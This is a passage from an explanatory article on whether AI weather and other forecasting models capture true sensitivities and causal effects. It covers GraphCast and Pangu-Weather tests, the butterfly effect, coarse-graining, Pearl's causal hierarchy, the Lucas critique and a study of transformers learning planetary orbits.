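The gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. GraphCast's error still fell by 75 per cent with the parameter changes included, so under this procedure much of the improvement came from the parameters instead of the starting state.

The gap is smaller partly because the rule discarded changes that helped only GraphCast. The rise in Pangu-Weather's improvement from 14 to 21 per cent is more informative, but the rule used Pangu-Weather to select the changes, so this is not an independent test. Vonich and Hakim warn that the procedure can miss errors common to both models and errors in the reconstruction of past weather used as the truth. They also suspect that some of the parameter changes merely fitted individual dates. A third model, or observations not used in the procedure,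 would provide a stronger test.

### Comparing with known mechanisms

Without a reference model, researchers can still check whether the sensitivities make physical sense. This is the weakest test, because physical knowledge is often enough to predict only their approximate locations and their signs.

In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (2025), Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues examined an ECMWF model that learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements. Its 12-hour temperature forecast for the Kerguelen Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, depended mainly on satellite readings to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. When the model forecast air pressure over Ireland in November 2022, as the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived, longer forecasts depended on readings from further west. Laloyaux and colleagues see this as a sign that the model tracks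 moving storms, though they concede that some of their interpretation is speculative.

In the convection benchmark, AFNO's sensitivities were also in roughly the right region, but their relative error was 1.4, which someone looking only at the map might have missed.

No independently trusted adjoint was available for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so Chen and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They studied CTEFNet, a network that uses 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data to predict sea temperatures in the central Pacific for the next 24 months. It forecasts with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. They averaged the network's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

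From about nine months before an event, the forecast became sensitive to warmer water in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds. This fits a well-known feedback in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water flow east. The forecast also depended on cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic, which researchers already regarded as a precursor of El Niño.

The pattern barely changed when Chen and colleagues left out any one event, including each of the three strongest, and CTEFNet's responses to realistic perturbations matched its gradients. However, a model that is wrong about every event in the same way can still pass both checks, so only the match with known mechanisms is evidence about the real ocean. Chen and colleagues call that match consistency, not validation. CTEFNet learned from simulations by 18 climate models, so it may have picked up those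 models' sensitivities instead of the ocean's. Because gradients describe only small changes around particular events, Chen and colleagues also caution against treating them as a complete account of what causes El Niño.

### Testing many perturbations together

Weather centres use ensembles to combine forecasts with new observations. If a thermometer shows that the forecast was too warm, the centre also has to decide how much to correct the wind. It checks whether the ensemble members that are too warm there also tend to have too much wind. The *covariance* of two variables measures how strongly their errors go together. To get the covariance right over many forecasts, a model has to carry a whole set of perturbations forward correctly.

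Slivinski and colleagues gave several AI models this task. Every six hours, the models had to combine real surface pressure readings with an 80-member ensemble. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, SFNO and one version of NeuralGCM all became unstable within four weeks. A version of NeuralGCM that includes randomness stayed stable but had larger errors than the physics-based model. Filtering out small-scale noise stabilised GraphCast, but its errors were nearly three times as large as the physics-based model's. Slivinski and colleagues therefore blamed inaccurate covariances as well as the noise.

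Toedtli and colleagues got a much better result from GraphCast. They used MPAS for the best estimate of the weather and used GraphCast only to forecast the differences between 20 ensemble members. Every six hours, the system recentred the members on the best estimate. In a test on a month of real observations from 2018, the ensemble's spread and covariances were similar to those of a system that used MPAS for both tasks. At most heights, the best estimate was at least as accurate as the MPAS-only system's.

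Near the top of GraphCast's atmosphere, the results got worse after about two days. Toedtli and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including false sensitivities there and errors from extending GraphCast's output to greater heights. When they traced the effect of a single temperature reading over the North Pacific, GraphCast and MPAS produced a similar circulation at and above that spot, but GraphCast lacked the weak opposite circulation that MPAS produced below it.

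The different setups may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In Toedtli and colleagues' system, MPAS kept correcting the centre of the ensemble, so GraphCast's errors had less chance to build up. The system also used aircraft, balloon and satellite data, so it depended less on covariances to infer what nobody had measured. Toedtli and colleagues acknowledge that GraphCast's limited role may have helped.

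Good covariances are compatible with the flawed gradients that Tian and colleagues found. Ensemble members differ by about as much as ordinary errors in the starting data, so they reveal little about much smaller disturbances, whose growth AI models often miss. Covariances also combine the effects of many inputs. Suppose both variables in the two-variable example start with independent errors of typical size 1. After one step, the variance of $x_1$ is $0.9^2+5^2=25.81$, the variance of $x_2$ is $0.8^2=0.64$, and their covariance is $5\times0.8=4$. Now take a model with the two inputs swapped:

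$$\text{next } x_1 = 5\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2, \qquad \text{next } x_2 = 0.8\,x_1.$$

It gives exactly the same variances and covariance, so it would pass this ensemble test. But anyone who used it to find the system's weak point would push $x_1$, and the real effect on the next $x_1$ would be 0.9 instead of 5.

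## Accurate weather models that miss small disturbances

In the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than larger ones, and by a different process. Some evidence suggests that AI weather models forecast well partly because they miss this fast growth.

### The butterfly effect in the strict sense

People often use "butterfly effect" for any kind of chaos, including simple chaotic systems such as Lorenz '63, where small errors grow at the same average rate however small they are. If errors double every two days, reducing the starting error to a tenth extends the useful forecast by about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 6.6 days, so with good enough measurements one could forecast as far ahead as one liked.

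The strict sense goes back to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz and applies to systems with motion on many scales. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, then spread to the large ones. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres wide to the whole globe, 2.5 days to spread from 100 to 1,000 kilometres, 1.25 days from 10 to 100, and so on. An error that starts in features 10 kilometres wide spoils the global forecast after 8.75 days. However small the features in which the error starts, the total never exceeds

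$$5+2.5+1.25+\dots=10\text{ days}.$$

Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no measurements can extend it beyond a fixed limit. The usual estimate for the real atmosphere is about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023) explain in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that errors grow fast mainly where rising moist air releases heat, such as in thunderstorms. Errors in today's starting data are so large that slower growth in large weather systems usually dominates. The fast growth would dominate if those errors fell to 10 or 20 per cent of their current size.

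### Starting forecasts ever closer together

To test a model for this effect, researchers start an ensemble of forecasts from nearly identical states and measure how quickly they spread apart, usually by the variance of the wind. They then repeat the test with smaller and smaller initial differences. Nobody can run this test on the real atmosphere, because it would take a second Earth that differed from ours only by a tiny disturbance. Researchers therefore compare the results with those of a physics-based model, which has flaws of its own.

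In 2023, Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. They started both models' forecasts from a day in June 2021 with many thunderstorms over North America, using either ordinary starting errors or the same errors reduced to a thousandth of their size. All the three-day forecasts of high-altitude wind were about equally accurate. With ordinary errors, Pangu-Weather's wind variance after three days was about half of ICON's, and both models' forecasts spread apart in roughly the same places.

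With the tiny errors, ICON's spread grew enormously within hours, while Pangu-Weather's only tripled in three days. Pangu-Weather's spread ended up about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's in variance, or roughly 300 times smaller in wind speed, and its pattern was nearly unrelated to ICON's. In Pangu-Weather, a tiny error behaved like a scaled-down version of an ordinary one, so anyone relying on its forecasts would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable arbitrarily far ahead.

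In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig extended the test to six AI models with very different designs. They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, including fast growth that began near rain, fast growth that began in small features, and a limit to how far ahead the model could forecast. No AI model showed all six signs. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model trained on more varied data, showed none.

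Rounding errors on graphics processors caused the apparent fast growth of disturbances in some of the other models. When Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and the spread in GraphCast shrank to about a fifth of its previous size. Someone who measured only the growth rate would have mistaken this numerical noise for the growth of real weather disturbances.

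They also ran 45-day ensembles from ten sizes of starting error. In ICON, each reduction in the error extended the useful forecast by less than the one before, up to a limit of 12 or 13 days by their measure. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each reduction added about the same amount of time. ICON showed a limit even with grid points 80 kilometres apart, when its winds were about as smooth as those of most of the AI models. A lack of fine detail is therefore not enough to explain why Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit.

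*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) examined four models that use random numbers to generate their own ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and a version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger features over time, as they should. The paper also reports that the models have difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of these differences in small features.

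The evidence for this second finding is thin. In features about 400 kilometres wide, the spread in three of the models started at its maximum, so it could not grow. Only NeuralGCM started well below that level, and its spread shrank. The comparison also used a single starting date and no vanishingly small errors, so it does not really test the strict butterfly effect.

### Training with and without the small scales

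In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing what a model sees in training. They used the two-scale Lorenz-96 system, which has eight slow variables $X_i$ arranged in a ring, each coupled to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$. With their settings, the equations are

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt}=X_{i-1}(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})-X_i+20-\sum_{j=1}^{32}Y_{i,j},$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt}=-100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1})-10\,Y_{i,j}+X_i.$$

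The slow variables $X_i$ stand for large weather patterns, and the fast variables $Y_{i,j}$ stand for small features such as clouds. The product terms move activity around the ring. The terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ act like friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks of the same design on either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables, with time steps equivalent to between 36 minutes and six hours of weather. A network trained on the slow variables with six-hour steps forecast them well, but its small errors grew at the same rate whatever their size. A network trained on all the variables with 36-minute steps reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

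This sevenfold gap combines the effects of two changes. A network with 36-minute steps needs ten times as many steps to reach the same date, so its own mistakes have more chances to add up. Measurements of how fast tiny errors grow in the slow variables help separate the two effects. The doubling times were calculated from the average growth rates, which varied considerably between starting states.

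| | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True system | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, 36-minute steps | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, 36-minute steps | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, 6-hour steps | 2.81 | 30 hours |

Leaving out the fast variables while keeping the same 36-minute step cuts the growth rate of small errors to about a ninth. Lengthening the step once those variables are gone makes hardly any difference. At these rates, a tiny error grows about 80-fold in a day in the true system, but less than twofold in the network trained on only the slow variables with six-hour steps.

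### Why leaving things out can help

Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the cause *coarse-graining*, which means leaving small scales, fast changes or some variables out of the data. A model trained on such data can still learn the average effect of what is missing. Suppose the next value of $x$ is $0.9x + y$, where $y$ is a fast variable that averages $0.05x$ but fluctuates widely around that average. A model trained only on $x$ learns to forecast $0.95x$, which is right on average, but it cannot represent a disturbance to $y$.

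No network is exact, so every step of a forecast adds a small mistake. In the network trained on all variables, these mistakes grow about as fast as small errors do in the real system. They grow much more slowly in the network trained on the slow variables. The trade-off depends on the models being imperfect, because someone with the exact equations and starting state could both forecast the slow variables and know the effect of every push to a fast one.

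Slower error growth may also help explain why AI weather models work. Forecasting from past records alone would require $10^{30}$ years of data, according to one older estimate, but today's models learn from about 40 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse-graining and better learning methods each explain part of this difference.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network as much as possible and cover the remaining hours with the others, but the researchers ran each network alone. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and the forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. Tiny errors grew fast with one-hour steps, at first mostly in small features, but those forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

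The researchers call the fast growth "butterfly-like" but do not claim it is the real butterfly effect. The one-hour network can become unstable near the poles, which they excluded from the main comparison. It also produces too much variation in the smallest features, and its fastest growth is not always near rain. They ruled out some numerical noise as the cause by using higher precision and checking that identical starts gave identical forecasts.

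The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence for coarse-graining than the Lorenz-96 result because only the time step changed. In Lorenz-96, a shorter step made little difference unless the fast variables were also present. The step may matter more in Pangu-Weather because its training data contain some fairly small features. But the one-hour network also has to run 24 times for each run of the 24-hour network, so some of the lost skill may come from accumulated errors and instability.

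### The rival explanation

Selz and Craig offer a different explanation, which starts with errors in the training data. AI weather models learn from *analyses*, which are estimates of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in the tests. Most models also learn by minimising squared or absolute error, which favours a forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass 100 kilometres east or west of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error puts it over the city. A model that averages over all the outcomes consistent with an uncertain starting state should barely react to a tiny change in that state.

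The Lorenz-96 experiments count against averaging as the main cause. All the networks were trained to minimise squared error, yet those trained on complete or nearly complete data reproduced the fast growth of small disturbances. GenCast also fails the test, even though it samples possible outcomes instead of averaging them. Errors in the analyses can't be essential to the failure either, because networks trained on exact simulation output with the small scales removed also lacked the fast growth.

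But the two explanations overlap. Averaging blurs a forecast only when the data leave the outcome uncertain, and coarse-graining is one way to make it uncertain. Complete and exact data leave nothing to average over, so the experiments show that averaging alone does not remove the effect. Averaging may still contribute when data are missing.

The explanations imply different remedies. If coarse-graining is the cause, finer and more complete data should help. Selz and Craig expect that even a much more detailed record of past weather would not be enough, because its errors would still be far too large. They suggest training a model on ensembles of physics-based simulations that start with tiny perturbations, although it would then learn the effect as the physics-based model simulates it.

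### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to *backcast*, or predict earlier weather from later weather. They kept the same data and network design but swapped the inputs and outputs. On past weather from 1979 onward, the forecasting network made useful predictions up to 9.1 days ahead, and the backcasting network up to 6.5 days back.

Backcasting, or running a model backward in time, should be nearly impossible in a system with friction, because friction shrinks differences over time and running backward magnifies them. In Lorenz '63, small errors grow about 16 times as fast backward as forward. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the Lorenz-96 equations backward, the values blew up almost at once. The same happened with a network trained on complete data, but a network trained on slow variables with long steps backcast successfully.

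Skilful backcasting is a sign that fast, strongly damped processes are missing from the data. This check is useful because it needs only the records and a second round of training, not a trusted simulation. The backcasts were worst relative to the forecasts in the tropics, where friction and heating are especially strong. This is consistent with some irreversible processes remaining in the data.

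However, successful backcasting doesn't show which disturbances a model is missing, and a model can backcast well even when it is missing none. For example, suppose the next value of $x$ is $0.9x$ plus a random number. In a long record, $0.9x$ is the best estimate of both the next value and the previous one, so the past is as predictable as the future. Without the random number, the previous value would be $x/0.9$, and errors would grow with each step back.

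### Whether the missing sensitivity matters

In the Lorenz-96 experiments, the network that more accurately reproduced how small disturbances grow made worse forecasts. A model can therefore forecast large-scale patterns well without reproducing the growth of every small disturbance, and it may even forecast better without doing so.

The AI models in Selz and Craig's tests do respond fairly realistically to perturbations as large as ordinary errors in the starting conditions. The perturbation that diverted the forecast for Typhoon Chanthu was about that large, so a search for harmful changes of that size can still succeed. Coarse-graining was never meant to hide weak points, and a developer who wanted to hide them would have to remove other information. Knowing how tiny disturbances grow would be of little use for steering the weather, because countless unmeasured ones would also affect the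 outcome.

Selz and Craig have so far seen no sign that the missing effect harms daily forecasts, because errors in the starting conditions are currently too large for it to matter on average. It could matter in rare situations when forecasts sometimes fail badly, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone moving into the mid-latitudes. The missing effect is clearly a defect when the models are used to study the limits of prediction. Selz and Craig trust physics-based models more for that research, though they point to Vonich and Hakim for another view.

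Many conventional models already filter out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that small, fast motions, by contrast, matter a great deal for weather and climate. They are most concerned about AI climate models, whose developers often reduce detailed simulations to a 100-kilometre grid or to daily averages before training. In idealised tests, models trained with some variables missing have failed to reproduce how a system responds to a change in outside forces, which is what people want a climate model to predict.

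## Whether forecasting data determine the effect of an intervention

Suppose $x_1$ is exactly −50 times $x_2$ in every record of the two-variable example. The system can keep this ratio indefinitely. From $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = -1$, the next values are $0.9 \times 50 - 5 = 40$ and $-0.8$, and 40 is again −50 times −0.8. An analyst who has these records but doesn't know the true rule could fit any of three rules for the next $x_1$.

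| Rule for the next $x_1$ | Forecast when $x_1 = -50x_2$ | Effect of raising $x_2$ by 1 | Effect after six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8x_1$ | $-40x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $0.9x_1 + 5x_2$ | $-45x_2 + 5x_2 = -40x_2$ | +5 | +13.5 |
| $0.7x_1 - 5x_2$ | $-35x_2 - 5x_2 = -40x_2$ | −5 | −7.2 |

All three rules forecast perfectly, and more records of the same kind would not help the analyst choose between them. The rules differ only by multiples of $x_1 + 50x_2$, which is zero in every record. For any number $c$, the rule

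$$\text{next } x_1 = \left(0.8 + \frac{c}{50}\right)x_1 + c\,x_2$$

fits equally well, and $c$ is the effect of a unit push to $x_2$. The records are therefore compatible with any effect at all. The same problem arises in larger and nonlinear systems. Adding a function that is zero at every recorded state to the forecast map leaves every forecast of those records unchanged, but it can change the sensitivities completely.

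Some interventions have the same effect under all three rules. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while lowering $x_1$ by 50 keeps the state on the recorded line and lowers the next $x_1$ by 40. One record off the line would determine the effects of the other interventions, because the rules give different results there. For example, starting from $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, they give 0, 5 and −5 for the next $x_1$. Natural fluctuations can supply such records if they move the two variables separately.

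Real variables rarely change exactly in step with each other, but many come close. Outside the tropics, for example, large-scale winds closely follow the pressure pattern, so weather records contain few cases in which one changes without the other.

### Seeing and doing

More varied records do not always help. Suppose the coastal town in the earlier plywood example keeps weekly records over many hurricane seasons, and plywood sales are high in half of the weeks. A storm follows 18.2 per cent of the weeks with high sales and 3.8 per cent of the others, so every combination of high or low sales with a storm or no storm occurs many times.

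In one model of these records, plywood sales cause storms. In another, storm warnings, which the town did not record, increase sales. These warnings go out in half of the weeks. Storms follow 20 per cent of the weeks with a warning and 2 per cent of those without, regardless of sales. Sales are high in 90 per cent of the weeks with a warning and 10 per cent of the others. Both models reproduce the records exactly. But if the town bans plywood sales, the first model predicts storms after 3.8 per cent of weeks, while the second predicts them after 11 per cent, the same as before the ban.

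*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual way to write such models. A *structural causal model* consists of the variables of interest, outside variables that the model does not explain, a function for each variable of interest that computes it from other variables, and a probability distribution for the outside variables. In the warning model, sales and storms are each a function of the warning and chance.

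The *do-operator*, written $do(X = x)$, represents an intervention that replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all the other functions unchanged. A ban on plywood, for example, replaces the function for sales with "low". In the warning model, the probability of a storm given low sales is 3.8 per cent, because low sales are a sign that there was no warning. The probability rises to 11 per cent given $do(\text{low sales})$, because sales are then low whether or not there was a warning.

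These two probabilities belong to different levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's *causal hierarchy*. The first level covers what people observe without intervening, and the second covers what happens when they intervene. The third covers what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether last week's storm would still have come if sales had been low.

### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

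*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) presents the causal hierarchy theorem, which generalises the plywood example. Observations of a system determine the effects of every intervention on it only if all structural causal models that match the observations also match the system's responses to interventions. According to the theorem, this almost never happens, even with unlimited data.

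"Almost never" here means that the systems for which observations are enough have *measure zero* among all structural causal models, as a line has zero area within a square. If someone drew a system's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting one of these systems would be zero.

The theorem concerns only whether observations determine the answer to *every* question about interventions. They may still determine the answer to the one that matters, as they do for a push along the recorded line in the two-variable example. Real systems also aren't random draws, so a true model can belong to a set of measure zero. The true model of the town does, because plywood sales have exactly no effect on storms, and zero is only one of infinitely many possible strengths for that effect.

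Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that the true model belongs to a smaller set. Sometimes background knowledge supports this assumption. In other cases researchers argue that it excludes only a set of measure zero, but the plywood example shows why that is a poor reason to ignore a possibility.

The theorem applies to neural networks of any size. Xia and colleagues built structural causal models in which a separate network computes each variable. They proved that such a model can match any structural causal model at all three levels of the hierarchy, provided that the variables have finitely many values and there are no causal cycles. But many settings of the networks fit the same observations and respond differently to interventions, so the observations alone don't determine which setting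 is right. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a similar limit for models that describe a system in coarser variables.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

In their review *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Researchers often state these assumptions in a *causal diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and marks variables that share hidden causes.

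Suppose the town had recorded its warnings, and we assume that nothing else affects both sales and storms. We can then compare weeks that had the same warning but different sales, and average the results over how often warnings occur:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low sales})) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low sales}, w) = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.11.$$

This gives the right answer without a ban. If the records omit the warnings, the same diagram does not determine the answer. Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of rules for working out which effects can be determined from a given diagram and set of records. Xia and colleagues' algorithm does the same with neural networks. It builds the diagram into the networks and, if the effect has a unique value, estimates it. Neither method can test whether the diagram is right.

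The earlier bound on errors in predicted effects assumes that the state contains everything that matters. Weather forecasters usually rely on the same assumption. It is more plausible for the next day's air temperature than for next year's house prices, because house prices depend heavily on what people think.

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) ask how many experiments are needed before all the remaining models make the same predictions about interventions. They first show that if two models fit the observations perfectly but differ on 40 per cent of the permitted interventions, any method that chooses a model from observations alone can be wrong about at least 20 per cent of all permitted interventions.

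Their procedure keeps a list of all the candidate models that fit the records:

1. Find a permitted intervention, usually the cheapest, about which at least two candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
3. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost.

If the true model was on the list, the surviving candidates correctly predict the effects of all those interventions, including ones nobody has tried. In the two-variable example, a single push to $x_2$ would be enough, because it measures $c$.

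The guarantee holds only if the real rule is on the list. Suppose the real rule is $0.8x_1 + 0.1\,|x_1 + 50x_2|$, which also fits every record on the line. Raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 5 to the next $x_1$, so the procedure would stop after discarding every linear rule except the one with $c = 5$. That rule predicts that lowering $x_2$ by 1 subtracts 5 from the next $x_1$, when in fact it adds 5.

Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 pictures of three digits in which the colour of the ink indicated the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited one digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26 per cent of the time. Certifying how a network read an image took an average of 13.6 interventions. All the certificates were correct when the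 list of candidate descriptions included a correct description of the network. When the network bypassed a component that every description on the list relied on, certificates could be wrong without any sign of a problem. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of these invalid certificates.

Finding the informative experiment that uses the fewest resources can also be computationally hard. For the atmosphere or an economy, the need to experiment on the real system is a bigger obstacle.

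### Taxes and inflation

Economists faced this problem early because governments wanted to use forecasting models to choose policies. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak asked how much one needs to know about an economy's structure to make a particular decision. One of his examples was a monopolist who pays a tax. A simple version with made-up numbers illustrates his point.

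Suppose a monopolist with no production costs sells $q$ units at a price of $p = a - q$, where $a$ is the strength of demand, which varies from year to year. The firm pays a tax of $t$ on each unit. Its profit is $(a - q - t)q$, which is largest at

$$q = \frac{a-t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a+t}{2} = q + t.$$

If the tax has always been 2, the price has always been $q + 2$. As long as the tax stays at 2, a forecaster can use this equation to predict the price from the quantity without knowing anything about demand.

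Suppose the government orders the firm to sell one more unit than it chose to. The price will fall by 1, because buyers will take the extra unit only at a lower price. A forecaster relying on the records would predict that the price will rise by 1, because years with higher sales had higher prices. To predict the fall, the forecaster needs to know how demand responds to price.

A change in the tax is an intermediate case. If the tax has changed many times for reasons unrelated to demand, the forecaster can see from the records that each increase of 1 lowers sales by 0.5 and raises the price by 0.5, and can use that pattern without knowing why it holds. If the tax has never changed, the forecaster has to derive the effect from the demand curve and the assumption that the firm maximises its profit. What the forecaster needs to know therefore depends on how the proposed change differs from past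 ones, and a complete causal model is often unnecessary.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a change in policy can alter the patterns economists used to predict its effect, because people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. One of his examples was the link between inflation and employment. Suppose output rises 1 per cent above normal for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. If inflation has varied around 2 per cent and people have expected 2 per cent, each extra point of inflation in the records will coincide with 1 per cent more output.

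A government that relies on this pattern might aim for 5 per cent inflation to get 3 per cent more output. But once people expect 5 per cent, the gain disappears. The original model's forecasts could be excellent until the policy changed. Lucas accepted that the models of his day could forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to evaluate policies.

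The Lucas critique also applies to the do-operator, which replaces one function in a model and leaves the others unchanged. If people change their behaviour in response to the intervention, a model that treats their old behaviour as fixed will be wrong. A correct model would have to include how people form expectations, and that part of the model would have to stay the same under the new policy. Records from the old policy may not show whether it does.

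### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. Kepler's description is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit, but predicting a planet's path after a push requires something like Newton's law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network learns a description like Kepler's or a law like Newton's from orbits alone.

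Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its forecasts for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

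Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. For our solar system, they trained the network on 1 per cent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in five separate samples.

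The five samples gave five different formulas, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it may be unfair to expect the network to infer it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a meaningless formula.

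The experiment does not show that the network would wrongly forecast the orbit of a planet that had been pushed. The researchers measured how well the network adapted to a changed task, but did not move a planet and compare the new forecast with the new orbit. Because the network forecasts accurately from many different starting points, its forecasts must roughly reflect how orbits depend on where they start. The five formulas also do not prove that the network contains five laws of gravity. The search program had only a few mathematical operations to combine, and a formula fitted to poor predictions may be nonsense because the predictions are poor. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that someone specifies in advance, so it doesn't directly reveal what the network uses instead.

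In their experiments with the board game Othello, networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. These results suggest that training a network to forecast the next step does little to make it distinguish between states with the same next step, even if an intervention would affect them differently.

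In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit result depended on how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal representation gave a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Computing a gravitational force from such a map is difficult because the force depends on distance.

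Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to the positions it saw in training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back it could look. With a long history, the network behaved like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing it. With a short history, they report that it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position from only the last two:

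$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the mass of the sun. A network given only a few positions cannot fit the whole ellipse as easily, so it is more likely to learn how the sun's pull bends the path.

The two approaches agree on undisturbed orbits but should differ after a push. If something knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its whole history would be wrong, but Newton's formula would work again once both of its input positions came from after the push. Relying on a short history is an assumption that, much like a causal diagram, favours one of several models that fit the same orbits. This assumption is right for planets but would be wrong for a system in which the distant past has effects that the recent past does not show.

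### When success requires a causal model

The results so far concern models that only have to predict what happens when nobody intervenes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider a much stronger requirement, that an agent (any person or program that makes decisions) must choose well after a wide range of interventions. They prove that an agent that meets this requirement must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects the success of its decisions.

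The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a harbour master must decide whether to close a harbour. Closing it costs 1, and leaving it open costs 10 if a storm comes, so she should close it if the chance of a storm is above 10 per cent. We want to find out what she knows about $p$, the chance of a storm after someone warms the sea.

We tell her that with probability $q$ someone will warm the sea, and otherwise someone will prevent any storm. If $p$ is the chance of a storm when someone warms the sea, the overall chance of a storm is $qp$, so she should close the harbour when $10qp$ is greater than 1. We ask for her decision at many values of $q$. If she switches from leaving the harbour open to closing it at $q = 0.5$, then $p$ must be 0.2. We then repeat this for a cool sea and compare the two probabilities to find the effect of sea temperature on storms.

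Richens and Everitt use the same idea to work back from the variables that directly affect the outcome to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. The agent's choices are eventually enough to identify all the causal links and probabilities, including those of variables the agent cannot observe. This is surprising because each choice shows only which action the agent thinks is better for a single goal.

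The agent does not need to be perfect. If the harbour master sometimes makes choices up to 0.1 worse than the best one, she might switch anywhere between $q = 0.45$ and $q = 0.55$, and we would estimate $p$ to be between 0.18 and 0.22. In general, when the agent's shortfall is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may also go undetected. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose well after interventions.

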